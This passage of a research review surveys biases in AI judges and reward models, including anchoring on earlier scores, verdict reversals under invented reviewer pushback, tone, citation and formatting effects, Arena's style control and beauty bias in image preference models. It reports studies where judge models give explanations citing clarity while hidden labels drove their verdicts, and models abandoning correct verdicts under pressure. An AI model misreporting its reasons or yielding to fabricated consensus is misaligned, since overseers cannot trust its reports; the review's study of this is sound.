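| Qwen3-4B, tests | 58.4 → 43.8 | 71.1 → 73.8 | 64.8 → 58.8 |
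| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, writing code | 61.0 → 58.3 | 44.3 → 47.2 | 52.6 → 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, repair | 67.4 → 65.7 | 49.3 → 46.1 | 58.3 → 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, tests | 62.4 → 52.2 | 38.0 → 51.3 | 50.2 → 51.7 |

In five of the six rows, the judges moved away from A, the answer with the note, instead of following the crowd. Their accuracy therefore fell when A was correct and rose when B was, by as much as 13 points. This did not make them better at recognising correct code. Averaged over both orders, accuracy rose by at most 1.5 points and fell by up to 6.

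It is unclear why the judges avoided the popular answer. The note praises A's style, which is irrelevant when only correctness counts. But when a note said that A followed the recommendations of an expert handbook, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B moved strongly towards A, and its accuracy at judging newly written code rose from 61.0% to 78.1% when A was correct. The figures for Qwen3-4B need some caution, because Zhao and colleagues report that a general-purpose Qwen configuration gave a verdict in the required format on only about 44% of inputs. The accuracies before and after the note may therefore cover different pairs.

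The audit also casts some doubt on the low figures for the 2026 judges. Lukassen and colleagues attached the majority claim only to the worse answer, and a judge that distrusts majorities looks robust in that test. Its distrust could change its verdict only on pairs where it had originally preferred the worse answer, which make up 20 to 28% of the pairs for these judges. Claimed majorities, like padding, therefore need to be tested on both answers.

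### Scores from an earlier round

When a model revises an answer and resubmits it, the judge's prompt may still contain the previous score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that score affects the next one. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The plain prompt contained only the task, the text and the rubric. Another version described the text as a revision. The full version added an attempt number and a prior score drawn at random from between 0 and just under 4. Each model scored each text 100 times with each prompt at each of four temperatures, for a total of 192,000 evaluations.

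With the full version, seven of the eight models gave lower scores than with the plain prompt. The average score fell by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but barely changed for Llama-3.1-8B. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 14 for GPT-4.1. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer judges may react differently.

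Kapetanovic and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, the tendency to make an estimate too close to a number one has just seen. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people estimated that African countries made up 25% of the United Nations after a wheel of fortune stopped at 10, and 45% after it stopped at 65.

The new scores moved towards the prior ones, but the evidence that the number itself caused this is mixed. If it did, a prior score of 1 should lower the new score more than a prior score of 3.9. GPT-4.1 showed this pattern on one summary, where each additional point in the prior score raised the new score by 0.27. On a piece of creative writing, the average fell from 5.00 to 4.36, but the size of the prior score barely affected whether GPT-4.1 gave a 4 or a 5. In that case, the judge may have reacted to being told that the text had failed before.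 The two effects can't be separated with this design, because every prior score was a failing one and always came with an attempt number. The design also doesn't test whether a high prior score would raise the next one.

Wrong labels had a similar effect on verdicts with a known right answer. Kapetanovic and colleagues took 441 messages from a company's compliance system, which people had sorted into three classes. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it judged the messages without seeing the classifier's label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included it. The classifier had labelled the other 219 messages correctly. When the researchers put a wrong label in the prompt for these, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. An explicit warning to disregard earlier results prevented this loss, but the same warning did not reduce the drop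 in the summary's score.

### Pushback from claimed reviewers

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, asked nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to make judgments such as whether a chatbot's reply was safe. After each verdict, it told the model that three independent reviewers had all reached the opposite verdict, and gave an argument from each. The reviewers did not exist, and language models had written their arguments.

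After one such message, the judges reversed 32% of their verdicts on questions with two possible answers. After ten, they had reversed 44%. On a five-point scale, where the study mostly counted only changes of two points or more, the judges changed 22% of their verdicts after one message and 40% after ten. By comparison, repeating or reordering the prompt changed between 2% and 9% of verdicts, depending on the judge.

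The claimed consensus was the most effective opening message. Asking "Are you sure?" reversed 14% of two-way verdicts, and a claimed expert with 15 years of experience reversed 22%. But the expert message contained one argument and the consensus message contained three, so the extra arguments may have mattered more than the number of reviewers. A language model that adapted its arguments to the judge's replies over ten messages reversed even more verdicts, 55%.

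These rates are much higher than those for a single sentence about what most people believe. Here the models are different, the message contradicts the judge's own verdict and gives reasons, and the study selected difficult cases. On an ordinary sample from one safety dataset, the consensus message reversed 16% of two-way verdicts, compared with 29% on the difficult sample.

Under the scripted messages, 56 to 63% of reversals moved away from the correct label, so the reversals made the judges less accurate overall. This does not show that the judges reversed more readily when they were right, because a judge that is right 60% of the time and reverses verdicts at random will also move away from the correct label in 60% of its reversals. The objections could have improved accuracy only if the judges told good ones from bad ones, and in nearly all conditions they did not do this well enough.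 Most judges today give a single verdict and receive no reply, so the problem mainly concerns appeals and systems in which other models can argue with the judge.

### Do a judge's explanations mention the cue?

Experiments with other cues suggest that a judge's explanations rarely reveal these effects. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) labelled one answer in each pair as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950. On 100 pairs of answers to factual questions, GPT-4o picked the first answer 72% of the time when it had the newer date and 42% when it had the older one. The explanations from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the other judge in the study, never mentioned the labels and instead cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

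*The Judge Who Never Admits* extends the test to six judges and more kinds of label, and again finds that explanations hardly ever mention the labels. The two notable exceptions were Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B, which mentioned dates in 46% and 57% of their explanations on factual questions. The dates still shifted their choices by 37 and 32 percentage points, so mentioning a label doesn't show that a judge has resisted it. When the same two models judged short stories, they mentioned the dates in 0% and 5% of explanations. Dates shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories by 71 points, and its explanations never mentioned them.

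A judge's explanation can also change while its verdict stays the same. *Faithful or Fabricated?* uses the term rationalization bias for plausible explanations that cite features that didn't decide the verdict. Five small open models compared two summaries with the same content, under labels that were true, swapped or meaningless. When the labels did not change the verdict, an automatic comparison of wording found that the explanation matched the label in about 43% of cases for Mistral-7B, 25 to 35% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 10% or less for the other three models.

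None of these studies tested a claimed majority, and all their judges are older than the leading judges of 2026. Still, a developer should not assume that the claim had no effect just because the judge's explanation doesn't mention it. Running the same prompt without the claim is a much better check.

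## Do judges reward the look and tone of a written answer?

Whoever writes an answer, including a model in training, can choose its formatting, tone and citations, whereas a claimed majority has to be added to the prompt. Judges from 2025 clearly preferred answers with headings, lists and bold type. Judges from 2026 mark answers down for an emotional tone or an invented citation.

### Beauty bias in text

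In text, beauty bias concerns rich formatting that adds no content. Ye and colleagues trace the idea to earlier research that includes *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a study of both human and LLM judges. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reused its public dataset in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*. They report that it has 142 questions, each with one clean answer and four biased ones written by a GPT model. They also cite the 2024 study when warning that a confidently phrased answer with a subtle factual mistake can still earn a high score.

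According to Lukassen and colleagues' summary, its main result is that fake references and rich formatting sway both people and LLM judges. Researchers usually check a judge by comparing its verdicts with human votes, but a judge can agree with people and still be biased if the same features sway both.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* illustrates beauty bias with a question about which of two decimals is larger. Here is the wrong answer, first plain and then decorated:

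> 0.11 > 0.9
>
> **Analysis Summary:** After careful calculation: **0.11 > 0.9**

The decorated version mentions a calculation but does not show one. A judge with a beauty bias may prefer it to a plain answer that correctly puts 0.9 first.

### How strongly formatting sways a verdict

JudgeBiasBench, the benchmark in that paper, tests this on pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. A language model added attractive formatting to the worse answer and removed it from the better one, without changing the content. The benchmark measures what share of a judge's correct verdicts become wrong. The share was 41% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 22% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 18% for DeepSeek-R1 and 14% for o4-mini. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this was the largest of the twelve biases. For seven reward models, which turn an answer directly into a number and often supply the reward in training,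 the share was between 20% and 50%.

These figures include verdicts that would have changed by chance, since the judges did not see the same prompt twice. They may also be too low because of how the benchmark filtered its pairs. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked the rewritten pairs, and the benchmark kept only the 304 of 500 on which it still agreed with the human choice. Some of the removed pairs were probably just hard to judge, but if Gemini 2.5 Pro has a beauty bias of its own, the check also removed pairs in which the decoration was especially persuasive.

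There is good evidence that judges reward formatting. Soumik (2026) gave five judge models from 2025 the same content in markdown (a simple notation for headings, lists and bold type) and in plain prose. The share of verdicts for markdown exceeded the share for prose by between 0.10 (GPT-4o) and 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each pair appeared in both orders, so position bias cannot explain the preference.

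The effect may be smaller in direct scoring. Gao and colleagues had six judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, score answers from 1 to 10, and found that richer, more elaborate content had little effect on the scores. However, they had selected the 50 questions whose clean answers GPT-4o scored highest. These answers averaged 9.12, which left little room for more elaborate versions to score higher.

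None of these studies includes a judge model from 2026. CALM tests emotional tone and citations but not formatting, so the rerun by Lukassen and colleagues does not show whether the preference for formatting has weakened.

### Emotional tone counts against an answer

The tone test uses cheerful, sad, angry and fearful rewrites of answers to mathematics and science questions. For a question about the total price of two cars, the angry version of the better answer opens with "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" and then gives the correct total, $160.

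The table shows how the judges reacted to tone and to invented citations. The excess for tone covers rewrites of either answer. The arrows show the percentage of verdicts that favored the better answer before and after the change.

| Judge | Tone: excess per 100 | Tone on better answer | Citation on worse answer | Citation on better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 17 | 87 → 71 | 59 → 47 | 59 → 65 |
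| GPT-4o (2024) | 30 | 99 → 38 | 62 → 75 | 62 → 48 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38 | 94 → 18 | 59 → 94 | 59 → 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29 | 97 → 42 | 71 → 90 | 71 → 35 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31 | 98 → 38 | 74 → 87 | 74 → 35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35 | 97 → 27 | 67 → 89 | 67 → 30 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35 | 99 → 30 | 67 → 88 | 67 → 31 |

The excess understates how strongly tone affects these judges, because half of the rewrites gave the tone to the worse answer, which was already losing almost every comparison and so could hardly lose more often. When the better answer had the tone, all five 2026 judges picked the worse answer more often than not.

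The kind of emotion matters too. The median 2026 judge changed 80 of 100 verdicts when the better answer had an angry tone, 76 when the tone was fearful, 75 when it was sad and 44 when it was cheerful. Chance explains only about one of these changes.

Position bias almost vanished between 2024 and 2026, but the judges' reaction to tone did not weaken. The excess is 30 for GPT-4o and between 29 and 38 for the newer judges.

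Some of this reaction is reasonable, because an answer that insults the user is less helpful, and helpfulness is one of the criteria the judge is given. It is harder to justify rejecting a clear, correct and merely cheerful solution in favour of a confusing one. Part of the effect may also come from rewrites that made answers less clear. The test covers only questions with a definite answer, where emotion has little use, so a judge that marks down warmth in an arithmetic solution may well accept it in a reply to somebody who is grieving.

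### From trusting citations to punishing them

Ye and colleagues described authority bias as undue trust in answers that cite a source. Of the seven judges in the table, only GPT-3.5 Turbo still shows it. GPT-4o was already less likely to pick an answer with an invented citation, and the 2026 judges show this effect more strongly. Adding a citation to the better answer changed 14 of 100 GPT-4o verdicts beyond chance, compared with 26 to 35 for the newer judges.

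This habit raises the median 2026 judge's accuracy from 67% to 89% when the worse answer has the citation and lowers it to 31% when the better answer has it. The typed decision models show the same pattern, but more weakly.

GPT-6.1 Sol is the clearest example. It picked the answer without a citation 94% of the time when that answer was better and 73% of the time when it was worse, so its verdict depended much more on the citation than on quality. If citations are equally likely to appear on either answer, the five judges are about 60 to 63% accurate. GPT-6.1 Sol loses nothing, because it was right on only 59% of these 150 pairs to begin with, but the other four lose roughly 8 to 13 points.

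JudgeBiasBench adds a citation of an authority only to the worse answer, so a low loss of correct verdicts could mean that a judge ignores citations or that it penalizes them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's loss of only 3% fits either explanation. High losses are easier to interpret. Prometheus-7B-V2.0, a small model trained specifically for judging, lost 63% of its correct verdicts, so some judges still give citations far too much weight.

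Judges may be right to penalise these citations, since some are visibly fabricated. One book title is followed by "topic: bird migration and nesting behaviors", a leftover from the template. Newer models may be better at recognising such fabrications, which would explain why the reaction has grown.

When added to the better answer, invented quotes from famous people changed 41 of 100 verdicts of the median 2026 judge, invented books 40 and invented web addresses 31, before subtracting chance changes. If judges penalized these citations mainly for being implausible, the quotes should have changed many more verdicts than the books, since a statesman's remark about nesting birds is far less believable than a book on the subject. The nearly equal figures suggest that judges may penalize any unnecessary reference in a short answer. A test with real citations that support the claim would show which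 explanation is right, because a judge that detects fabrication should accept them, whereas one that penalizes citations in general should not.

Gao and colleagues also found a penalty in direct scoring, where a wrong or irrelevant reference lowered GPT-4o's average score from 9.12 to 3.94, about as much as a factual error did. The direction agrees with the pairwise tests, but the size of the drop is doubtful. They had kept an altered answer only if GPT-4o scored it at 9 or above, yet they reported an average below 4 from the same model.

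### How Arena adjusts its ranking for style

Style also affects rankings that rely on human votes. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site computes a ranking from these votes with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength. If the strengths of models A and B are a and b, the probability that A wins is

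P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

A model that writes attractive but mediocre answers can gain strength this way. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the organisation behind the site, therefore introduced style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain the method. It adds the difference in style between the two answers, z, and an estimate of how much that difference matters to voters, g:

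P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + g·z))

Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B. Without style control, A is stronger by the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41. Now suppose A always uses more formatting, with z = 1, and the votes as a whole give g = 0.5. Subtracting the effect of formatting gives a − b ≈ 0.41 − 0.5 = −0.09. If both models formatted their answers equally, we would expect A to win about 48% of votes, so B now ranks higher.

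The real version uses four features: the answer's length and how many headings, lists and bold passages it has. It divides the difference in length by the combined length of both answers. A gap of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40.

When the ranking controlled for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect, and formatting had a much smaller one.

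Arena still maintained a style-controlled text ranking after the release of Gemini Flash 3.5, as a user's question about missing data shows (andreferretti, *Text style control is out of sync*). A newer leaderboard adjusts for length, formatting and loading time (Scale AI, *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, 2025).

Li and colleagues acknowledge that this regression cannot prove that style causes votes. When a model explains its reasoning step by step, the answer becomes longer and often better. The regression may attribute the whole gain to length and subtract it from the model's score, so style control can penalise models whose long answers deserve their votes.

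*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added the number of emoji and five levels of tone, from very negative to very positive, to the regression. Very positive answers won 64% of votes against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones, but these win rates are weak evidence because the very positive answers may have come from better models. In the regression, which accounts for model strength, length and formatting, a very positive tone still helped, but its coefficient was only 0.03, compared with 0.24 for length. The number of emoji made almost no difference.

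People on Arena thus slightly favour a cheerful tone, while the judges of 2026 often reject a better answer because of it. This does not prove that the judges misjudge what people want. Arena's users ask about anything, and the answers they see are in the models' own tone, whereas Lukassen and colleagues tested deliberate rewrites of mathematics and science answers. Still, a developer who wants a judge to predict what users will like should check how it reacts to tone.

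### Is it wrong to prefer clear formatting?

Formatting often helps readers. Numbered steps are easier to follow than a long paragraph, and code is hard to read without its own block. A judge that prefers a well-formatted answer may therefore be right, if its task is to find the most useful answer and not just a correct one.

Soumik's results by subject give the defence some support. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred markdown in every comparison on mathematics and factual questions, but had no overall preference in creative writing. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 1.00 in mathematics to 0.25 in creative writing. A judge that rewards structure where it is useful would score roughly this way. However, each score comes from only ten questions, with the answers shown in both orders, and a preference with no exceptions looks more like a rule than an assessment of each answer.

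Soumik and a volunteer chose between the two versions of each of 30 answers to test whether people share the preference. They picked the markdown version 57% of the time, while four of the five judges picked it 73 to 97% of the time. The fifth, GPT-4o, picked it 53% of the time. Soumik concludes that the other four are biased.

That conclusion is convincing for a judge at 97% but uncertain for one at 73%. With only 60 human verdicts, the true human rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44 to 70%, and a judge's rate on 30 pairs is no more precise. The two people agreed with each other on just 53% of the pairs, so there was hardly a shared human preference to compare the judges with. The people also saw formatted headings and bullet points, while a text judge reads the hash signs and asterisks that produce them.

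A better experiment would measure how much formatting helps readers, instead of asking them which version they like. Researchers would write four versions of each answer: correct and plain, correct and formatted, wrong and plain, and wrong and formatted. Each reader would use one version, chosen at random, for a task such as finding a figure or carrying out the steps, and the researchers would record the reader's speed and mistakes. The judges would compare the same versions.

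A legitimate preference for formatting should be strongest where the formatting helps readers most, and should never make a wrong answer beat a correct one. A judge that favors formatting just as much when it doesn't help readers has a beauty bias. Testing a version of the answer with useless decoration, such as bold type on random words, would make it easier to tell the bias from a legitimate preference.

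Parts of this design already exist. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) presents the same scientific ideas in different writing styles and finds that style affects the judges' evaluations. This method separates style from substance but does not measure any benefit to readers. Li and colleagues said they hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting on Arena. Such trials would show how much formatting changes people's votes, though a vote can also reflect a reader's own beauty bias.

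## Do judges of images mistake beauty for quality?

Two kinds of model judge images, and the evidence of beauty bias is much stronger for one than the other. A preference model learns from human choices between images to predict which one people will prefer. It takes a prompt and an image and returns a single number. Widely used examples are PickScore, ImageReward, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3. A prompted judge is a general vision-language model, such as GPT-5 or Qwen3-VL, that receives written instructions and one or more images.

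Preference models clearly favour attractive faces and polished pictures, sometimes even when the user explicitly asked for something else. The few direct tests of prompted judges have found small effects or mixed results.

### People rank attractive faces higher

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, traced the bias from human raters to generated images. First, 47 people each ranked the faces in 20 sets of four. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Some participants ranked by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards, participants rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

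Comparing real photographs can separate attractiveness from technical quality, because real photographs should be free of flaws, such as a misshapen iris, that may lower a generated face's rank. When Mannering and colleagues compared only the two real photographs in each set, participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive. They did so whether they were asked to rank by fidelity (p = 0.0018) or by aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006), though the effect was larger for aesthetic preference (p = 0.028).

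One weakness is that participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces. Some may have given a face a high rating because they had just ranked it first.

To see whether the effect could change a leaderboard, the researchers simulated one from the participants' choices. It used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the winner of each comparison takes points from the loser. One team consisted of less attractive real photographs and the other of more attractive generated faces, with average attractiveness ratings of 34 and 68. Both started at 1500. Over 10,000 simulations, the generated faces finished at 1562 on average and the real ones at 1438. In the Elo system, a lead of d points corresponds to a win rate of

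P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 124 points therefore means that the attractive generated faces would win about 67% of comparisons.

In a second simulation, the real faces were the more attractive team, but they led by only 12 Elo points, a win rate of about 52%. The attractiveness gap was also much smaller, 10 points instead of 34. A straight line through the two results would put the generated faces about 19 Elo points ahead at equal attractiveness. By this rough estimate, attractiveness explains most of their 124-point lead in the first simulation. Mannering and colleagues chose the teams to create a contrast, so the result shows that attractiveness could distort a leaderboard, but not how much it distorts any existing one.

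### Preference models learn the same preference

The next test used 100 face images and an editing model that strengthens or weakens one of 40 attributes at a time, such as "attractive", "young" or "oval face". Four edits per attribute for each face gave 16,000 images, which the preference models scored with the caption "a photo of a face". The correlation between the strength of the attractiveness edit and the score was 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. For these four models, no other attribute had a stronger correlation.

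ImageReward's correlation was only 0.30, and it disappeared when each image had its own detailed caption. Its raters were told to consider fidelity, harmlessness and the match with the prompt, while PickScore's raters were told to click the image they personally preferred. This fits the effect of wording in the study of 47 people, but the preference models also differ in other ways.

Mannering and colleagues ran the same test on CLIP, which measures how well a text matches an image. Several of the preference models are built on CLIP, but attractiveness was not among the five attributes most strongly correlated with CLIP's own scores. The bias therefore probably came from training on human preferences.

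The model that edited the faces to be more attractive may also have made them look younger or the images cleaner. Unedited photographs avoid this problem. On two collections of real faces, HPSv3's scores had a moderate correlation of 0.35 with human labels of attractiveness, so attractiveness accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores (0.35²).

### How the bias changes generated faces

When Mannering and colleagues trained two image generators to score higher on HPSv2.1 and PickScore, the faces in the generated images became more attractive, younger and more often female. The researchers measured attractiveness with another model, which agreed with human labels on 81% of faces.

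The bias could also override the prompt. The researchers asked for "a photo of an unattractive face" and then adjusted the random noise from which the generator starts, in 20 steps, to raise the HPSv2.1 score. Images from the generator PixArt-α matched the prompt at first, with an average attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After the adjustment, the average was 0.87, and the HPSv2.1 score had risen from 0.284 to 0.348 even though the images matched the prompt less well. With SDXL-Turbo, another generator, average attractiveness rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

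As a remedy, they corrected the score after the fact. If S is the original score and A the estimated attractiveness of the face, the adjusted score is

S′ = S + β₀A + β₁

They chose β₀ and β₁ so that S′ contains as little information as possible about A while staying close to S. For images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this reduced the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's score from 0.33 to 0.09. Across 20 combinations of preference model and generator, every remaining correlation was 0.11 or lower.

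The correction is easy to apply, but any errors in the attractiveness estimate carry over into the result. The formula also doesn't account for the prompt, so it would penalise an attractive face even when the user had asked for one. Asking raters about fidelity instead of personal taste would reduce the bias at its source, although the study of 47 people suggests that some would remain.

### When the user does not want a beautiful image

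An artist may want a blurred photograph, clashing colours or a frightened face. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that preference models score images by a general standard of beauty instead of by such wishes. They took 300 ordinary image captions and had a language model add requests for usually undesirable features, such as poor lighting or missing detail. Each image generator then made one image from the original caption and one from the altered version.

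The preference models scored both images against the altered caption and should have scored the better match higher. Judgements from another vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, determined which image matched better, and these agreed closely with human ratings. The table compares the results with the correlations from the face study.

| Preference model | Correlation with attractiveness edits | Picked the better match (%) |
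|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 57 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 85 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 38 |
| MPS | 0.49 | 71 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 76 |

HPSv3 picked the image that better matched the prompt less often than random choice would. In one example, the prompt asked for a noisy image with poor lighting, and HPSv3 gave the polished image 11.56 and the one that followed the prompt 0.17. The prompts were not too hard to understand, since CLIP picked the better match 91% of the time and BLIP, a similar model without preference training, did so 97% of the time.

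The two columns rank the models differently. PickScore's scores depend strongly on how attractive a face is, yet it usually scores an unattractive picture higher when the prompt asks for one, so a developer can't infer one fault from the other.

HPSv3 also usually prefers happy faces, even when the prompt specifies a negative emotion. Guo and colleagues edited happy faces to look angry, fearful or sad, and paired each edited face with the happy original and a prompt for the negative emotion. HPSv3 picked the angry face 19% of the time, the fearful one 32% and the sad one 44%. BLIP picked them 96%, 79% and 95% of the time.

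The same pattern appears with real photographs. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate effects such as blur or film grain, and generated a clean image of the same subject for each. Although the prompt described the effect, HPSv3 scored the clean image 5.9 points higher than the photograph on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15.

A general standard of beauty is a defensible default when the prompt leaves the style open, since most users probably want attractive images. But here the prompt specified the style, so a judge that rewards beauty anyway is failing at its task. Guo and colleagues go further and object to any universal standard of beauty, which is a dispute about what judges should measure.

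### Do the raters or the training cause the bias?

Human raters are a likely source of the preference for attractive faces, because people have it too. Developers can strengthen a shared taste like this when they select training data. According to Guo and colleagues, HPSv3's raters had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time to qualify, and its developers kept only pairs on which the raters almost certainly agreed. These filters remove careless answers, but also many choices by people with unusual taste.

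Training on human preferences can add a fault that the raters did not have. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, compared HPSv3 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the vision-language model it was built on. They gave each model an image with a correct and an incorrect description, which differed in details such as the number or position of objects. Preference training had raised the model's accuracy at predicting human choices from 57% to 67%, but reduced how often it preferred the correct description from 89% to 77%.

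Su and colleagues attribute this to the training pairs. Suppose a model's score for image x and prompt c is

r(x, c) = a(x) + m(x, c)

where a(x) is the image's average score over all prompts, which includes its general appeal, and m(x, c) depends on how well it matches this prompt. An ordinary training pair has two images, x₁ and x₂, and one prompt. The difference in their scores is

a(x₁) − a(x₂) + m(x₁, c) − m(x₂, c)

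If people usually choose the more beautiful image, a model can often predict their choice from beauty, a(x), alone and never learn to check how well the image matches the prompt, m(x, c). Su and colleagues therefore added pairs with one image and two prompts, only one of which is correct. The model can't use beauty to pick the correct prompt because a(x) cancels, leaving a score difference of m(x, c₁) − m(x, c₂).

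When such pairs made up about a quarter of the training data, a small model predicted human choices almost as well as HPSv3 (66.3% against 66.8%). Generators trained on the small model's scores also followed prompts about numbers, colours and positions more accurately. By contrast, a generator trained on HPSv3's scores produced a photorealistic portrait on a black background when the prompt asked for a flat vector logo on a white one.

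### Prompted judges are less well studied

In the most direct test of beauty bias in prompted judges, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025, *Fooling the LVLM Judges*) asked eight judges to score how well 100 pictures of people matched their prompts, with and without a beauty filter. The filter only smooths or brightens the face, so it should not change the scores. Average scores rose for four judges and fell for the other four, with changes ranging from −8.3% for GPT-4o to +3.8% for LLaVA-1.5-13B.

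Hwang and colleagues conclude that the models, especially open ones, markedly prefer filtered faces, but the scores changed only slightly and in both directions, which is weak evidence of a preference. Other alterations raised scores more. For example, writing the prompt on the image itself raised GPT-4o's average score for indoor scenes from 1.14 to 1.64.

There is better evidence that prompted judges confuse appeal with technical quality. *Lost in Read-out* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) asked five open models whether the quality of a photograph was good or poor and compared their answers with average human ratings. All five overrated colourful images and underrated sharp ones. Four also favoured images that a separate model of aesthetic appeal rated highly.

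These errors arise in the models, though perhaps from other human preferences in the training data. They cannot come from the taste of the people who rated the photographs, because the errors are measured against those people's ratings. Li and colleagues could predict the human ratings much more accurately from the models' internal states than from the models' answers. On one set of photographs, predictions from the last layer had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.91 with the human ratings, compared with 0.54 to 0.80 for the answers. The internal states thus contained information about the photographs' quality that the answers did not accurately reflect.

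In small models used as judges, position bias can hide any effect of beauty. In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) had Qwen3-VL-4B choose the best of three or four images for each of 300 prompts about everyday life in ten countries. It picked the first image 49% of the time, compared with 28% expected by chance, and reordering the images changed its choice on 60% of the prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated its choices 0.77 on average, compared with 0.73 for a random image and 0.93 for the best available. The 8-billion-parameter version had almost no position bias.

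In the experiment with unbeautiful prompts, GPT-5-Chat picked the better match 85% of the time, as often as PickScore and far more often than HPSv3. This figure may be slightly too low because Guo and colleagues counted its ties as choices of the polished image. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one model, and none of these experiments includes a leading commercial judge from 2026.

### How judges compare with professional designers

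Beauty is harder to separate from quality in graphic design, because appearance is part of the task. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had ten professional designers compare posters, logos and similar work from four image generators. Two groups of five covered nine criteria between them, including colour harmony, typography and whether the layout matched the prompt.

Six prompted judges and three scoring models then compared the same designs. They agreed with the majority of the designers between 49.9% and 54.3% of the time, where random choice would give 50%. The scoring model HPSv2.1 did best, and the best prompted judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, reached 53.9%.

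Position bias explains part of this. Qwen3-VL-4B changed its choice on 77.5% of pairs when the two designs swapped places, and each of those pairs counted as half right. On the remaining 22.5%, it agreed with the designers 63% of the time, so its overall score was 0.775 × 0.5 + 0.225 × 0.63 ≈ 0.53. The 32-billion-parameter version changed its choice on 46% of pairs and agreed with the designers on 57% of the rest. The smaller model's agreement on the remaining pairs was probably higher because a judge with a strong position bias is consistent only on the easiest pairs.

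The designers also disagreed with one another. Zhu and colleagues report that a typical designer agreed with the majority 74.1% of the time, but they counted each designer's own vote in that majority. By that method, five people voting at random would score 69%.

A fairer figure is how often a designer agrees with the majority of the other four, with ties counted as half. The votes were 5–0 on 17.3% of pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%. In a 5–0 vote, every designer agrees with the others. In a 4–1 vote, four of the five do. In a 3–2 vote, the three in the majority each face a 2–2 tie and the other two are outvoted, for an average of 0.3. The result is

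0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.3 ≈ 0.60

Judges at 50 to 54% are still worse than another designer would be, but the gap is much smaller than the published figure suggests.

Low agreement alone does not show a beauty bias. The clearest hint of one comes from LAION-Aesthetic-V2, which scores an image's appeal without seeing the prompt. Its scores matched the designers' judgments of whether a design contained the right text only 41% of the time, so it tended to score the design with the worse text higher. With only four generators, a single one that produces attractive designs with misspelled text may explain this result.

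### Judges that neglect the image or the question

Some judges pay too little attention to the image for its beauty to matter. In the MM-JudgeBias benchmark, Lee and colleagues had 26 models score written answers to questions about images from 1 to 10. They then removed or replaced the image, the question or both, and scored the same answer again. If the score falls from y to y′, the drop as a share of the largest possible drop is

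(y − y′) / (y − 1)

A fall from 9 to 7, for example, is 2/8, or 25%. The table shows the average drop in percent. A careful judge should show a large drop, because it can no longer confirm that the answer is right.

| Judge | Black image | No question | Neither | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91 | 28 | 99 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 68 | 59 | 92 | 96 |
| o3 | 28 | 35 | 60 | 34 |
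| GPT-5.1 | 19 | 21 | 20 | 30 |
| Average of all judges | 29 | 32 | 55 | 52 |

GPT-5.1 barely lowered its scores even when it had neither the image nor the question, so it must have relied mostly on how good the answer sounded. Nearly all judges lowered their scores when an unrelated question replaced the original, and the average drop was 98%. The small drops when the question was missing are less worrying, because a judge can often infer the question from the answer and the image.

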